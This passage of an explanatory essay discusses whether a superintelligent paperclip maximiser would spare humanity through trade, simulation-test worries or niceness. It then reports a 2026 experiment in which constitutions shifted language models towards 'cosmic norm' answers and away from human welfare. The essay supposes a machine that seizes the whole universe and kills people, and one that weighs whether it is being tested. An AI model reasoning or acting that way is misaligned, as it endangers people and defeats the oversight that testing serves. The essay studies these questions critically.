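(1 − f) × r > t,

so for a trillionth, r has to be greater than t by only about one part in a trillion. Surely human judgement is at least that sensitive to the truth.

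Soares doesn't think so. People may be better than chance at telling good machines from bad ones in general, but this machine cares whether their decision depended on what *it* would do. It can review what they examined and see that they were looking in the wrong place. For a share as small as one star system, it would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, which he thinks a superintelligence could collect. By the same arithmetic, 40 tosses are enough for a trillionth and 20 for a millionth. Nobody knows whether a machine could be that sure of anything about human beings. Even the critics take little comfort in tiny shares, because a machine willing to set aside a trillionth of its resources for people might still kill a great many of them in a conflict or while rushing to get ahead of rivals.

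Another hope is that the machine will wonder whether it is being tested. Suppose people plan to run many copies of it if they survive, and to give it 1% of the universe in paperclips if it spared them. The machine can't tell whether it is one of these copies. But sparing people leaves it with 51% of the universe (half plus the promised 1%), and taking everything leaves it with 100%, so it takes everything.

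Friendly civilisations might secure our survival by making paperclips in their own regions in return. Soares expects them to do good where it takes fewer resources, and they have many other causes to support. Some readers suggested more motivated trading partners, such as people like us in other branches of the universe who succeeded in building a kind machine. They could offer some of their stars to the machines that other branches had built by mistake. One answer is that they wouldn't know whether their counterparts' machine made paperclips or gold obelisks, so they would have to divide their offer among many possible goals. How much they could offer depends largely on how soon they have all they can use. If their returns from extra resources are close to logarithmic, they could give away whole galaxies and lose little.

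In this story the paperclip maximiser spares people because someone who cares about them has traded for their survival. Soares similarly says that friendly aliens who might buy recordings of human minds from the machine would be acting from compassion, and that the machine's decision theory would have little to do with it. But buyers needn't be kind, and as one reader observed, other civilisations with frightening moral views might want something else done to us.

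So the hope for trade leads back to kindness, which Carlsmith examines directly in *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser). He imagines waking up in an alien civilisation whose people want different things than he does. A nice person wouldn't kill them all, even if she were strong enough to get away with it. She isn't making a trade, since she needs nothing from them and has nothing to fear, and she doesn't have to share their values. Carlsmith groups this attitude with liberalism and respect for boundaries. It resembles the norms that Critch expects civilisations to agree on, but the nice person would respect the aliens' boundaries without any agreement.

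Yudkowsky thinks this kind of niceness is unique to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that machines won't have it by default. Soares thinks building it into a machine would be about as hard as making the machine safe in every other way. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may be right, but is more interested in what human niceness consists of. He also worries that the reasoning behind mistrust of machines can make more and more agents, including other humans, seem unfit to remake the universe as they choose.

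Carlsmith's question matters whatever machines turn out to be like, because it also applies to people. If nobody offered a person with that much power anything in return for sparing the weak, and her choice wasn't correlated with that of someone stronger, trade would give her no reason to spare them, but we would still want her to.

### What language models choose

Researchers can put some of these questions to existing AI systems. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar problems. Some test whether a language model can reason about such problems, and others measure which decision theory its answers favor. Perez and colleagues had written an earlier set in 2022, but those questions had become too easy to distinguish between current models.

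A 2026 project used the newer questions as a check on a larger experiment. *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* reports attempts to change models' choices by giving them a "constitution", a document of principles to read before answering. The constitution began as 37 clauses modelled on an early set of rules by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Six imaginary delegates then proposed amendments. According to *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's own page, five represented Kantian ethics, consequentialism, contractualism, virtue ethics and the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and the sixth represented acausal norms. A final step combined the amendments into versions based on a 10% or a 90% belief in Bostrom's cosmic host.

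The models then made choices in 30 stories based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each, one answer put human welfare first, one reduced suffering and one followed cosmic norms. Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18% of the time. The rate was 3–7% for two versions of Claude Opus and 0–11% for two of OpenAI's GPT models, which mostly chose to reduce suffering. The 90% constitution raised Gemini's rate by 17 percentage points, and the 10% constitution lowered it by 15.

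Claude's three versions responded to the 90% constitution in different ways.

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Most of these figures come from three runs of the 30 stories, or 90 answers. A change of 3 points is about three answers and could easily be chance. A change of 17 points is about 15 answers, which is less likely to be chance, though three runs of the same story are hardly independent tests. The models also wrote the stories and the constitutions, so the results may reflect how they handle science fiction as much as their attitude to distant civilisations.

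To test whether the mentions of aliens caused the increase, the project tried a constitution that didn't mention aliens, simulations or human welfare. It was mainly about choosing policies that many different agents could all follow. Gemini's rate of cosmic answers rose by 25 points, more than with the constitution that mentioned aliens. For its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose by 26 points with this constitution and 12 with the 90% constitution.

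The project takes this as a sign that Gemini was responding to decision theory. But the document combined updateless and functional decision theory with ideas from Kant and Rawls, so Gemini might equally have been responding to a moral argument about universal rules. The document also left out an instruction to put preventing severe suffering above everything else, and that alone could have made cosmic answers more common.

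The Newcomb questions provide some independent support. After the models read the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory, Claude Opus 4.5's moved 12 and GPT-5.1's moved 6. Yet Opus gave the cosmic answer in the stories hardly more often than before, so a model can lean towards evidential reasoning without applying it there. The open model OLMo 3.1 gave more cosmic answers in the stories but moved towards causal decision theory on the questions. A version of it that reasons at length before answering gave answers that were mostly too confused to score.

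One story separated the two kinds of reason unusually well. In "Empathy Engine", the cosmic option meant accepting the intense suffering of trillions of simulated beings. Several models chose it without a constitution but rejected it after reading the 90% version. Most of them cited the constitution's instruction to prioritize preventing severe suffering, which is a moral rule. One version of the Chinese model Qwen3 instead wrote that if similar agents everywhere adopted a policy of tolerating such suffering, they would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation. Another version of Qwen3, which answers without first reasoning at length, still chose the cosmic option.

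A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, and this was one story with a handful of runs. The project suggests giving Gemini a constitution of the same length and structure with its decision theory scrambled, to see whether the effect remains. A more direct test would remove the evidential reason, as Levine and colleagues did with the fishing hook. If the story specified that nobody else's choices were correlated with the model's, an answer based on trade should change, while one based on a moral rule should not.
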